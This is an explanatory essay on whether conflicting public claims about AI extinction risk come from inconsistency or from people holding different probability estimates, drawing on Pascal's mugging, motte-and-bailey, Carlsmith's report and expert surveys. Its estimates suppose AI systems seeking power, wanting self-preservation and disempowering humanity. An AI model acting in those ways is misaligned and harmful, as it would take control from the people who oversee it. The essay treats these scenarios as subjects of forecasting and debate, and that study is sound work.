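# Whether differing probability estimates explain the mixed messages about AI risk

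## The accusation of inconsistency and the reply that different people are speaking

Some researchers, philosophers and campaigners warn that advanced artificial intelligence could kill everyone or leave people permanently without control over their future. Some of them argue that even a small chance of human extinction justifies action now, while others say that extinction is nearly certain unless the world changes course. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the second kind of claim in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where "it" means superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans at practically every mental task.

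Strictly speaking, the two sentences are compatible, because someone who says that even a small chance would be enough hasn't said how large the chance is. But listeners reasonably infer that the speaker thinks it is small. Someone who could see flames coming out of a neighbour's roof would not tell the fire brigade that even a one percent risk of fire would merit a visit. Once listeners have made that inference, the near-certain sentence sounds like an exaggeration.

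Based on this impression, critics accuse people who warn about AI of switching between the two framings to suit the argument at hand. This is the oscillation charge. A common answer, the heterogeneity reply, is that the newspaper reader has heard from two people who hold different estimates, and nobody has switched.

### The basic concepts

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability. Someone whose credence in rain tomorrow is 10 percent would consider nine-to-one odds against rain fair. P(doom) is the informal name for a person's credence that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. The expression goes back at least to a 2009 comment on the forum LessWrong, and newspapers picked it up in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4. An existential catastrophe is an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of what humanity could have become. Extinction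 is the clearest case, but permanent subjection to machines would also count, even if billions of people were still alive. People who quote a P(doom) differ on which of these outcomes they include, what period they cover, and whether they assume that somebody builds superintelligence.

Three names recur among those worried about AI risk. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, puts the risk at over 90 percent. The forum post *MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us* notes that this estimate is at odds with the views of almost everyone else who thinks seriously about the subject. Toby Ord, the philosopher who wrote *The Precipice*, has put the risk at about one in ten. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, came to treat AI risk as an outstanding opportunity for donors.

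The suspicion of small probabilities comes from Pascal's wager. Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century French mathematician, argued that one should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. His argument compares what a believer gives up with the expected value of believing, which is the value of the reward multiplied by its probability. If the reward is infinite, any probability above zero makes the expected value infinite, so the evidence for God's existence hardly matters.

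Pascal's mugging leads to a similar result without infinity. In Speyer's version, from *Pascal Cuts Both Ways*, a mugger claims, with no evidence, that something incredibly bad will happen unless you hand over five dollars. He is probably lying, but he can make the threatened harm as large as he likes. If the harm grows faster than your credence in it shrinks, multiplying the two eventually favours paying. Most people take this as a sign that something is wrong with the multiplication, or with relying on it unchecked at such extremes. Where the extremes begin is a matter of judgement. The blog post *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* suggests that people who have learned to think with numbers can cope with odds of 1 in 100 and even 1 in 10,000, but mostly confuse themselves at 1 in a billion.

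By that standard, Ord's one in ten is far from Pascalian, since ordinary safety engineering deals with much smaller risks. The newspaper phrase "even a small chance" can therefore refer to two different arguments, one based on a probability like that of losing at Russian roulette and the other on a probability with sixteen zeroes after the decimal point. Only the second is Pascalian, and much of the dispute comes from mistaking one for the other.

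The accusation of inconsistency takes the form of a motte-and-bailey charge. The philosopher Nicholas Shackel named this tactic after a type of medieval castle, and *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte* (Alexander, 2014) popularized the term. The castle has a bailey, which is pleasant, productive land that is hard to defend, and a motte, an ugly tower that is easy to defend. In argument, someone makes a bold claim, retreats to a modest one when challenged, says they meant that all along, and returns to the bold claim once the challenger has gone. One of Alexander's examples is people who predict a "singularity" with certainty because the word only means a time of unimaginable technology, but who use it the rest of the time for a specific scenario of runaway machine intelligence.

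### From Pascal's mugging to motte-and-bailey

The best-known early version of the complaint was about the case for prioritizing AI risk, not about switching. It came from the journalist Dylan Matthews, who attended a conference of effective altruists at Google's offices in Mountain View in the summer of 2015 and wrote about it for Vox in *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015). Effective altruists try to work out by evidence and calculation how to do the most good. Matthews was troubled that many participants ranked AI risk above global poverty, and he was also troubled by their reason. In a passage that the blog post *My expected value is bigger than yours* (2021) reproduces, the common response to his doubts was that even a "very, very, very small likelihood of us decreasing AI risk" outweighs poverty relief, because 10^52 future people might exist. Matthews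 objected that "you could use this logic to defend just about anything".

Matthews's numerical example shows why. Suppose that a $1,000 gift to MIRI lowers the probability of extinction by 10^-17. Multiplied by 10^52 future lives, that saves an expected 10^35 people, far more than any other charity could. Now suppose the true reduction has about fifty more zeros after the decimal point. The expected benefit falls to a minute fraction of one life, and the donation is a waste. Matthews did not believe anyone could tell the two cases apart, though the recommendation depends entirely on which one is true.

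Carey (2015) replied quickly in *A response to Matthews on AI Risk*, pointing out that MIRI had rejected this style of argument years earlier and that Yudkowsky had invented Pascal's mugging as an unsolved puzzle, not as a way to raise money. Carey added that Matthews had treated reasons for uncertainty about AI as reasons for extreme disbelief, when someone who does not know should guess nearer to 50 percent than to 10^-15. Carey also borrowed a comparison from Rob Wiblin, a speaker at the conference. A volunteer in a US presidential campaign has between a 1 in 100,000 and a 1 in 10 million chance of swinging the result, yet people do not dismiss campaigning as a philosopher's trick.

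Alexander (2015), in *Stop Adding Zeroes*, agreed that Pascalian arguments are shaky and wrote that the AI risk movement "neither depends on it nor uses it very often". He still objected to Matthews's smaller number, which he read as 10^-66, because he thought no sane person should ever assign a probability that low to a real event. For comparison, he calculated the chance that, in one particular second, a tornado lifts a researcher off the ground, a meteorite hits him, terrorists blow up the building he lands on, a named pair of candidates tie a presidential election, and he turns out to have won the lottery twice running. The result was about 10^-65, ten times more likely than Matthews's figure. The argument is good as far as it goes, but it establishes only that the chance is not absurdly small. A suspicious reader would also notice that Alexander disowned the Pascalian argument and then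 defended its multiplication at length.

Matthews apparently heard correctly. A commenter under Carey's post who had also attended the conference confirmed that "people definitely used this reasoning", and noted that Matthews had attributed it to participants and never to MIRI. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016), Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and later ran Open Philanthropy, recalled hearing similar reasoning years earlier. Most of the MIRI admirers he met between 2007 and 2011 based their case on the idea that the goal was so important that an infinitesimal chance of success would make MIRI the best charity, while MIRI itself "consistently opposed arguments of this type".

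This is an early form of the heterogeneity reply, and it is fairly strong evidence that an organisation and its supporters can send out different messages without anyone changing their mind. But it doesn't fit the picture of two camps with two estimates. The people who gave infinitesimal probabilities were MIRI supporters, and they were estimating the chance that a donation would work. They could have thought catastrophe very likely and still argued as they did. Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, argues more generally that the decision to act depends on the probability that the action averts the disaster, which can be minute even when the disaster is probable. So Carey's "nearer to 50 percent" is a sensible estimate of whether dangerous AI is possible, but it doesn't help determine what $1,000 would achieve. His election comparison is better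 because it concerns the right quantity.

The other half of the oscillation charge, the retreat from a bold claim to a modest one, appears in a forum thread from the spring of 2025. *AI Doomerism in 1879* (Gross, 2025) had drawn attention to a chapter by George Eliot whose narrator imagines self-repairing machines displacing humanity. A commenter whom other participants address as Matthew replied that if a Victorian novelist could foresee the argument, the details of modern machine learning cannot be what persuades people of it. When pressed, the commenter distinguished the modest claim that advanced AI could be dangerous, which needs little evidence, from the substantial claim that doom is "likely rather than merely possible", which needs a great deal. The commenter compared the modest claim to saying that aliens or human cloning might be dangerous, and thought it served as the easily defended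 position in a motte-and-bailey.

The distinction is sound, and anyone who argues about AI risk should keep it in mind, but the allegation is weaker. Alexander's definition requires someone who makes the bold claim and then retreats from it, and the commenter named no such person. When another participant asked for specific people or public statements, the commenter only restated the position. Elsewhere in the thread, after someone else doubted that the main arguments for doom even claim to be rooted in deep learning, the commenter quoted the announcement of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The quoted passage makes a bold claim and does not retreat from it. The participant who had asked for examples considered a credence above 5 percent entirely reasonable, did not personally go above 50 percent, and was still very concerned. Each of them might be wrong about AI, but the allegation applies only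 to someone who argues for one position and then retreats to the other.

Critics also disagree about which claim is the motte, the position that is easy to defend. Some treat the book's thesis, that after anyone builds superintelligence by present methods "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die", as the extreme claim. But Raemon (2025), in *Mottes and Baileys in AI discourse*, took seriously the worry that this thesis could serve as the motte, with a sprawling and ineffective regulatory apparatus as the bailey it protects.

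Critics who try to avoid this problem by answering the best statement of the case have trouble identifying it. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complained that there is "no single text that unifies the AI safety community" and no standard argument to respond to. They had some reason to want one, since they founded Mechanize, an AI company, and report that critics say its work will destroy the world. They chose to treat Yudkowsky as the community's central figure and his book with Soares as the closest thing to a canonical case.

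That choice was defensible, but it had a drawback. Alexander describes the weak man, a mirror image of the motte-and-bailey in which someone attacks a real opponent who does not represent the rest. If most people who worry about AI are far less confident than MIRI, then refuting the book does not refute their views, and they can fairly say so. A commenter under the essay answered that many effective altruists do accept the book's argument, so somebody has to deal with it. Alexander foresaw this kind of deadlock, in which one side alleges a weak man and the other a motte-and-bailey, and he advised people to stop debating the label and name the proposition. That works for two people in conversation, but a newspaper reader has no one to ask which proposition is meant.

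### The reply in five steps

The heterogeneity reply offers a way out of the deadlock. Screwtape makes the general point in *Mob and Bailey*, without mentioning AI, that what looks like one person switching between two positions may be two people who each hold one consistently. Applied to AI risk, with its premises written out, the reply is as follows.

1. Credences in an AI catastrophe differ widely between people, including people who all regard the danger as serious.
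2. Each framing comes from people whose credence fits it. Those who speak of a small chance think the chance is fairly small, and those who speak of near-certainty are nearly certain.
3. They mean what they say. The figures they give in public are their real estimates, and nobody has shaded them for effect.
4. So nobody need have contradicted himself. The contradiction lies between speakers, and no single speaker has asserted both sides of it.
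5. So nobody answers for the contradiction. A critic may challenge any one speaker's estimate, but cannot hold that speaker to somebody else's.

The first three steps are factual claims that surveys, published statements and the record of particular disputes can support or undermine. The fourth follows from them as long as it keeps the words "need have", because a wide spread of opinion shows that the mixed message could arise without anyone switching. It doesn't show whether any particular person switched.

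The fifth step is different because it follows from the fourth only if individuals alone can be answerable for inconsistency, and ordinary life offers plenty of counterexamples. If two salesmen from one firm sincerely promise a customer incompatible things, the customer can rightly complain to the firm. A crowd of strangers who happen to be alarmed about the same thing has no organization to answer for what its members say. The people who warn about AI fall somewhere between the firm and the crowd, and effective altruists were already arguing on their own forum in December 2015 about how closely they resembled the firm.

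## How far estimates of AI catastrophe differ, and what each one measures

The heterogeneity reply starts from the claim that credences differ widely, even among people who all regard the danger as serious. One of them says 99 percent and another says 10, but these estimates conflict only if both people are answering the same question. A forecaster who gives a 20 percent chance of rain tomorrow doesn't contradict one who gives a 70 percent chance of rain this week. Estimates of AI catastrophe can also differ without conflicting.

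### Outcome, period and condition

The choice of outcome alone can change an estimate fourfold. Ryan Greenblatt, who has written about how an AI takeover might go, guesses that a takeover would have about a 25 percent chance of ending in literal human extinction. Someone who shares that guess and puts the chance of a takeover at 35 percent would put the chance of extinction from a takeover at about 9 percent. If asked for their P(doom), this person could honestly give either number. One commenter on the forum post *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* (2025) called this ambiguity their biggest problem with the expression.

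The periods that estimates cover vary just as much. King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, notes that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently uses p(doom) to mean the chance that AI ever kills us. Most surveys stop at 2100 or after a hundred years. A steady risk of 1 percent a year adds up to about 10 percent over a decade and 63 percent over a century, so an estimate means little without a stated period.

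The condition matters most when comparing MIRI with everyone else. If "it" stands for superintelligence, a person's overall estimate is roughly

P(catastrophe) = P(someone builds it) × P(catastrophe, given that someone builds it)

Someone who is 95 percent sure that superintelligence would kill everyone, but thinks there is an even chance that governments will ban it in time, would put the overall risk at about 48 percent. That person agrees with MIRI about the technology but is more hopeful about politics. The same forum post recommends giving the two figures separately for this reason. A commenter objected that the conditional figure can also mislead, because nobody will build superintelligence with exactly today's techniques, and listeners will mistake the figure for a forecast of where the world is heading.

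### The near-certain estimates

The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is conditional, so it leaves open how likely anyone is to build superintelligence. MIRI's call for a ban makes sense only if a ban might work. Alexander (2025), in *Book Review*, found MIRI "kind of cagey" about its own probability that AI wipes out humanity, but estimated that MIRI's figure was around 95 to 99 percent.

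Yudkowsky has been less guarded in conversation. In *A.I.’s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025), a New York Times article, a reporter recalled that at their first meeting Yudkowsky put the chance that AI would kill the reporter at 99.5 percent. Read literally, this is a stronger claim than the book's, because it leaves hardly any room for a successful ban or for the reporter to die of another cause. The decimal place deserves little weight, but the figure may also depend on a condition that newspaper readers have no way to know about.

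In August 2025 Yudkowsky advised people to stop exchanging p(doom) estimates. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reproduces the thread, which gives five reasons. A useful estimate would depend on what people do about the danger. People who give the same number may have very different pictures of how things work. The figures are rough log-odds, and forcing an intuition into that form may damage it. Most people lack the calibration training that would make their number meaningful. Finally, people have come to treat the number socially like "some sort of weird astrological sign". Yudkowsky would rather ask what minimum policy a person thinks would prevent extinction.

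Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds for a claim, and they measure how much evidence it takes to move from one probability to another. Going from 50 to 75 percent takes evidence that triples the odds, from 1:1 to 3:1. Going from 95 to 99.5 percent takes about twice as much evidence, because the odds rise roughly tenfold, from 19:1 to 199:1, and tripling them twice would raise them ninefold. People who are nearly certain of catastrophe can therefore disagree widely without outsiders noticing, because all their estimates sound like "we are going to die" to an outsider.

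The first two of Yudkowsky's reasons seem right, but they are better reasons for saying more than a number than for refusing to give one. People who claim on the cover of a book that everyone dies should expect to be asked how sure they are. One commenter found it odd that someone with such strong opinions about the outcome would object to the question. Others complained that the replacement was even vaguer, because it didn't specify whose policy it meant or how much remaining risk would count as prevention.

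### Ord's one in ten and Carlsmith's five percent

*Critical Review of The Precipice* reports that Ord's 2020 book, *The Precipice*, put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six, and attributed roughly ten percentage points of that to unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with ours. Existential catastrophe is a broader category than extinction. Even 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that Ord advises, lost this distinction when it introduced the book in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (2020), telling listeners that Ord saw a one in six chance of humanity "being extinguished this century".

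Ord based his AI estimate on the expert community's view that AI able to outperform humans at almost every task had about a one in two chance of arriving within the century. If nearly all the risk comes from such AI, his overall estimate of 10 percent implies a risk of about 20 percent once it exists. He warned that each of his estimates could easily be off by a factor of three in either direction, which for AI gives a range of about 3 to 30 percent.

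In October 2023, Ord still put the risk at 10 percent. His expectations about timing have since become more definite. In a conversation that Wiblin recorded in July 2026, Ord gave 2038 as the median date for transformative AI, by which he means systems capable enough to take over the world if they wanted to. He also favoured a moratorium on superintelligence. If the danger from such systems were still one in five, and they were nearly certain to arrive this century, the overall risk would approach 20 percent. Ord did not make this calculation, but it illustrates how an overall estimate can double while its author's view of how dangerous the technology is stays the same.

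Joseph Carlsmith reached a lower number by a longer route. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, broke the danger into six claims about the years up to 2070 and estimated each on the assumption that the earlier ones hold:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans, and understand how power works (65 percent).
2. There are strong incentives to build them (80 percent).
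3. It is much harder to build ones that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to use (40 percent).
4. Some of these systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage (65 percent).
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered (40 percent).
6. That amounts to an existential catastrophe (95 percent).

Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5 percent. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen above 10 percent. He calls the original figure "highly-unstable" in the report, and in the discussion of the draft he gave a range from 0.1 to 40 percent.

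It would be unfair to hold Open Philanthropy to Carlsmith's 5 percent estimate, even though it employed him and published the report as part of its "Worldview Investigations" project. *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021), in which Carlsmith announced the work, describes it as personal and not Open Philanthropy's "institutional views". Other organisations have given estimates as their own. In the same discussion, Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, quoted a 2017 summary in which 80,000 Hours wrote "We estimate" and put the risk of a severe, even existential, catastrophe from machine intelligence within a century at 1 to 10 percent, a figure to which an outsider could fairly hold the organisation.

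### How much of the gap comes from the question

Nate Soares, who co-wrote MIRI's book, reviewed Carlsmith's report and answered the same question about 2070, which allows a direct comparison between someone in the near-certain group and someone in the ten-percent group. He gave the first claim 85 percent, and gave 95 percent each to alignment being too hard and to catastrophe following from that. The product is about 77 percent, which he treated as a lower bound.

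| Estimate | Outcome | Period | Stated condition | Stated figure | Implied figure once such AI is possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, according to Alexander | AI wipes out humanity | None | None, though the book assumes someone builds superintelligence | 95–99% | 95% or more |
| Soares, answering Carlsmith's question | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | By 2070 | None | Over 77% | About 90% |
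| Ord in 2020 | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | About a century | None | 10% | About 20% |
| Carlsmith in 2021 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | By 2070 | None | 5% | About 8% |

MIRI's estimate of 95 percent and Carlsmith's of 5 percent are 90 percentage points apart. When Soares answers Carlsmith's question, the gap shrinks to about 72 points, so different questions account for roughly a fifth of it and the rest is real disagreement. That disagreement is not mainly about when advanced AI will arrive, because if it does arrive, Soares's estimate is about 90 percent and Carlsmith's is about 8. These last two figures, from the last column, are approximate because they come from dividing each overall estimate by the author's own probability that the technology arrives or becomes feasible.

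*Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* collects probabilities from a range of people whom Open Philanthropy asked to comment. Twelve reviewers gave estimates on the record, with a median of just under 3 percent. The philosopher David Thorstad gave 0.00002 percent, or one in five million. Leopold Aschenbrenner gave 0.5 percent, Neel Nanda 9, Eli Lifland 30 and Daniel Kokotajlo 65. All of them had read the same argument and were estimating the same event by the same date.

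Their comments show where they disagree. Thorstad gave the third claim a 0.1 percent chance and the fifth 0.5 percent, because he wanted a stronger argument that AI systems would seek power at all and doubted that they could disempower people permanently. Soares thought humanity could fail at alignment even if it was not especially hard, because people would respond incompetently and learn too little from early accidents. Open Philanthropy later paid for forecasts from 21 superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events. They were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three claims, and gave the third, on the difficulty of alignment, a 58 percent chance compared with his 40. But they gave only a 5 percent chance that the resulting damage would grow until humanity lost control, and their overall estimate was 1 percent. So someone who expects AI to be dangerous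 can still give a low estimate if they expect people to fix the problem in time.

Bensinger and Carlsmith also disagreed about whether multiplying the probabilities of successive stages is a sensible way to estimate anything. Bensinger objected that a 5 percent chance of catastrophe means 95 percent confidence that it won't happen. That seemed too confident to Bensinger, who saw catastrophe as the natural continuation of the world's current state and concluded that the method must be at fault. Carlsmith replied that refusing to split a claim into parts can hide how many things must go wrong together. Gregory Lewis, another participant, added that good forecasters often split questions this way, because people tend to overestimate the chance that something dramatic happens.

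Both sides have a point, and one person's estimate can differ by about twenty points depending on whether they multiply the probabilities of each step or judge the overall risk directly. Kokotajlo gave six probabilities that multiply to about 44 percent, but a considered overall estimate of 65 percent, with a note expressing worry about this fallacy.

### What the surveys found

Individual estimates could be unrepresentative, so it helps to survey a whole group. The 2021 surveys are old, but they remain useful because they reached the people who were working on the problem at the time.

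In *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, Bensinger (2021) put two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, most of them at OpenAI, MIRI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and two academic centres. The first was how likely the future is to be drastically less valuable than it could have been because of too little technical safety research. The second was how likely the same outcome is because AI systems don't do what the people deploying them intended. Neither question specified a date. The 44 people who answered gave median estimates of 20 percent for the first question and 30 percent for the second. The lowest pair of answers Bensinger quotes was about 2 percent for each question, and the highest was 98 and 96 percent.

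The wording covers far more than extinction. One respondent noted that a future can be wonderful and still drastically worse than the best available. Another answered 50 percent to the second question but said the figure would be closer to 15 percent on the most plausible narrow reading. A third answered 96 percent but would have said 85 percent if careless deployment did not count as an unintended result. Many respondents also said their probabilities were uncertain or unstable, or might change if they spent more time on the question.

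Estimates differed by employer. On the second question, the five respondents who named MIRI as their employer had a mean of 80 percent and a median of 70, while those from OpenAI had a mean of about 21 and a median of 26. The MIRI mean and median imply that three of the five answers were between 60 and 70 percent and the other two were 90 or above. So most of the MIRI staff who answered in 2021 gave estimates below the near-certain one that the organisation now gives. Some of that difference may come from the question, since an overall estimate includes the chance that nobody builds dangerous AI. But even within this one small institute, on the same question in the same month, the three lower answers were at least twenty points below the other two.

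In 2017 Bensinger wrote that at least 80 percent of the safety researchers at five leading organisations would assign a probability above 10 percent to a statement much like the first question. Among the respondents who came closest to that description, 11 of 19 (58 percent) did. Bensinger accepted that this cast some doubt on his original claim, though the field might also have changed. If someone who works in the field can misjudge colleagues by this much, a newspaper reader has little chance of knowing what "AI safety researchers" believe.

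A second survey from the same period produced noticeably lower numbers. In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021) sent their *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* to 135 safety and governance researchers, and 75 replied. The mean probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI at any time was 23 percent and the median was 10 percent, or 5 percent for the next fifty years alone. Their definition included war and deliberate misuse, which should, if anything, have made their figures higher than Bensinger's.

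The median tripled between two surveys of overlapping groups less than a year apart, and MIRI's larger share of Bensinger's respondents doesn't explain the increase. When Bensinger left out both MIRI and everyone who had named no employer, the median on the second question was still 26 percent. He suspected that the answer format had some influence. Clarke and colleagues offered a menu with fourteen options below 10 percent and only two above 90, which may have made low answers seem normal. Bensinger left a blank to fill in, but his respondents knew that he worked at MIRI and thought the risk was high.

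Clarke and colleagues also asked how catastrophe would come about, if it did, and again found little agreement. Every scenario they offered, from a single hostile superintelligence to a war that AI makes worse, received 70 percent or more from at least one researcher, while the medians for the named scenarios were all between 10 and 12.5 percent. The researchers' median confidence in their answers was 2, on a scale from 0 (answers picked at random) to 6 (as certain as one is about a fair die). The disagreement over scenarios supports Yudkowsky's second complaint, that people who give the same probability of catastrophe may fear quite different things.

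AI researchers in general are less worried than safety researchers, but the gap is smaller than one might expect. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading conferences and in leading journals. Their median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment within a hundred years was 5 percent. The mean was 14.4 percent, almost three times the median, because a minority gave high estimates. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported objections to the framing of the question. That criticism is a reason not to treat 5 percent as a measurement of the risk, though it matters less for comparing how far people differ. AI Impacts, the group behind the survey, repeated it in 2024, but its *FAQ* (2025) still listed those results as coming soon.

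Debate does not necessarily bring estimates closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to predict rare events, held an Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in which experts and superforecasters estimated various dangers and then tried to change each other's minds. They still disagreed significantly afterward. For extinction from AI by 2100, the middle 90 percent of estimates ranged from about one in a million to 37 percent, even after excluding seven participants who had answered zero.

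The Forecasting Research Institute's most recent figures, reported in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), come from the ninth round of its expert panel, in May and June 2026. The panel estimated the chance of a catastrophe related to AI in which more than a tenth of the world's people die within five years. The median expert gives this a 2 percent chance by 2100 if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and a 10 percent chance if progress is so rapid that AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030. The second figure equals Ord's, and a headline could easily present it as confirmation, but the panel was asked about mass death and Ord was writing about the permanent loss of humanity's potential. The panel's question includes catastrophes that most people would survive, and it excludes a permanent takeover that killed no one.

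An earlier report from the same panel shows how easily an estimate can be reported as the answer to a different question. The panel had asked experts what share of their fellow panellists would say in 2030 that a given scenario best matched reality. The institute first reported the answers as plain probabilities. According to the discussion under *Introducing LEAP* (2025), critics objected, and the institute changed the text to say that the average expert expected 23 percent of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

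### Two camps or a continuum

People who give the heterogeneity reply usually describe two groups, one that puts the probability of catastrophe at about ten percent and one that is nearly certain of it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field 2025) seems at first to support this description. Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of belief, "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent". People who think future AI will have no goals of its own also tend to think that we can always switch it off and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. People who expect AI to develop a drive for self-preservation tend to think researchers should worry about catastrophic risks.

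The two camps in Field's survey separate sceptics from people who are concerned about AI risk, so they don't capture the difference between Ord and Yudkowsky, who would both be on the concerned side. The clusters are also groups of opinions that tend to go together, which doesn't mean that people fall into separate groups. Only one in ten of the people Field emailed took part, and the survey measured agreement with statements on a five-point scale, which can't distinguish someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 15 percent from someone who puts it at 95.

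Better evidence comes from a February 2026 survey of people who attended a Summit on Existential Security, a gathering for leaders in the field. Fifty-nine of them allowed the organisers to publish their estimates of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25 percent and the mean was 34 percent. Answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent, with the middle half between 14 and 50 percent. The most common range was 20 to 29 percent. A smaller cluster of answers was at 50 percent or higher, including nine at 70 percent or higher.

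That is a broad hump with a long tail, and the tail has no obvious break. Many respondents fall between the ten-percent group, which ends at about 30, and the near-certain group, which begins at about 90. Some well-known people do too. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, has said 70 percent, and Kokotajlo more recently said 70 to 80. Geoffrey Irving, a computer scientist who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said 50 percent in October 2026, assuming someone creates superintelligence. That is close to MIRI's condition, so his middle position can't come from optimism about a ban. Some people, including Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano, give more than one number and so appear in more than one place.

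The summit had its own selection effects. Critics who commented on the published results thought the organisers had drawn heavily on one intellectual circle. One critic listed five others, including those around MIRI and the campaign to pause AI, and an attendee replied that about half of the five were decently represented. If the MIRI and pause groups were not, the survey could have missed a second peak near 100 percent. Even if such a peak exists, the many estimates between 30 and 90 percent are hard to reconcile with a picture of two camps.

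The estimates are also unstable, which blurs the boundaries between groups further. Ord's factor of three spans the whole ten-percent group, and Carlsmith's range extends beyond both ends. Moving from 10 to 30 percent requires evidence that raises the odds by a factor of about four, which a single striking experiment might provide. Many of the differences within the ten-percent group are therefore probably noise, and the same person might give a different estimate within it next month. Moving from 5 to 95 percent requires a factor of 361, which is too large to result from a change of mood.

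Estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe differ enormously, mostly for real reasons, both between organisations and within them. They differ by more than they need to for the first step of the reply to hold. But speakers don't divide as neatly as people tend to assume into those with low estimates, who say "even a small chance", and those with high estimates, who say "almost certainly". Neither phrase naturally fits a speaker whose estimate is 50 percent, though that speaker could be tempted to use both.

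### Who thinks the chance is tiny?

The second step of the reply is that each framing comes from people whose own probability estimates fit it. This is plausible for the high-probability framing, since MIRI's leaders evidently are nearly certain of catastrophe. It is harder to support for the Pascalian framing, which would have to come from people who think the chance is tiny but urge action anyway.

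A 10 percent chance of extinction is far too high for a Pascal-style argument, which relies on a tiny chance of an enormous loss. It implies about 800 million expected deaths among people now alive. At 1 percent the figure would still be 80 million, more than died in the Second World War by most counts. These figures leave out the 10^52 future people who troubled Matthews, so they hold even for someone who cares nothing for future generations. Ord has written that a risk of one in 100 would also make AI a key global priority, and that probability is still far larger than those in Pascal-style arguments.

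Alexander says most people in AI safety think there is "some chance, 5 or 15 or 30 percent" of catastrophe, and puts his own figure below 25 percent. He mainly argues in the review that it is hard to make the probabilities work out without leaving at least a 5 to 10 percent chance of the full nightmare within a decade. Unlike Pascal's wager, this argument would fail if the probability were one in a billion.

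Some people give tiny estimates. Thorstad, a critic of the case for worrying, gave one in five million, and some tournament participants gave one in a million or below. But among people who work on the danger, the lowest answers Bensinger quoted were about 2 percent, and nobody in the published results from the 2026 summit went below 5 percent. MIRI's early admirers spoke of infinitesimal chances, but they were estimating what a donation could achieve.

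A campaigner who says that even a one in a million chance of extinction would justify action probably believes the chance is thousands of times higher. Many people in the surveys could sincerely call the risk small, in the sense that they expect things to turn out well, but hardly any both think it is tiny and spend their careers warning about it.

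## Why a contradiction within a group need not be a contradiction in any member

The fourth step of the heterogeneity reply is a matter of logic, so readers can assess it even if the second step is doubtful. It holds that a newspaper reader could hear "even a small chance is enough" on Monday and "we are almost certainly going to die" on Thursday without anyone having contradicted himself. We can test this step by assuming that each message has its own sincere speakers, then asking what the mixture of messages implies about any one of them.

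### Mistakes about groups and their members

The fallacy of division is the assumption that what is true of a whole must be true of its parts. A choir can be deafening even though none of its singers is. A critic who hears both messages from "the AI safety people" commits this fallacy by concluding that a particular AI safety person is inconsistent, because the two messages may have come from different people.

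The ecological fallacy, a statistical relative of the fallacy of division, is the mistake of inferring how two traits are related in individuals from how their group averages are related. Robinson (1950), in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, gave the classic demonstration, using 1930 US census figures for people aged ten and over. About 10 percent of foreign-born residents were illiterate, compared with about 3 percent of native-born residents, so the correlation between foreign birth and illiteracy was positive, though weak (0.118 on a scale from −1 to 1). Across states, however, the correlation between the percentage of residents who were foreign-born and the percentage who were illiterate was −0.526. Anyone who had only the state figures would have guessed that immigrants were more literate than natives. The usual explanation is that immigrants tended to settle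 in states where the native-born were unusually literate.

Robinson also explained why the state figures can't settle the matter. A table sorting a state's residents by birthplace and by literacy has four cells. The state percentages come from the table's row and column totals, and many different sets of numbers in the cells add up to the same totals. Similarly, many different combinations of views among a movement's members could produce the same public statements.

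The mistake that concerns AI campaigners is known online as the "goomba fallacy". Heddwen Newton, who writes the language newsletter English in Progress, explains it as mistaking two groups with contradictory views for one group that contradicts itself. The name comes from a cartoon featuring Goombas, the mushroom creatures in the Super Mario games. Know Your Meme traces the cartoon to a January 2024 post about video game journalists, and describes an outsider who receives conflicting opinions from a community and imagines "a sort of hivemind" behind them. The complaint is older than the cartoon. Newton quotes a forum user who remembered someone asking the readers of Slashdot, a technology site, how they could all hate the movie industry and love Star Wars. The same user proposed calling this the Muhammad Wang fallacy, because Muhammad is the world's most common first name and Wang its most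 common surname, but it doesn't follow that most people are called Muhammad Wang.

Newton classed the goomba fallacy as guilt by association, and a reader objected that it was really composition. The reader is right about the first step of the reasoning, in which "some of them believe it and some of them deny it" becomes "they both believe and deny it". But critics usually go on to tell one particular person that *you* people can't make up your minds, which is division. The blogger Glyph objected to the first step because "to be self-contradictory, one needs to have a self". That objection works well for a crowd of forum users, but less well for a company or an institute, which can adopt positions of its own.

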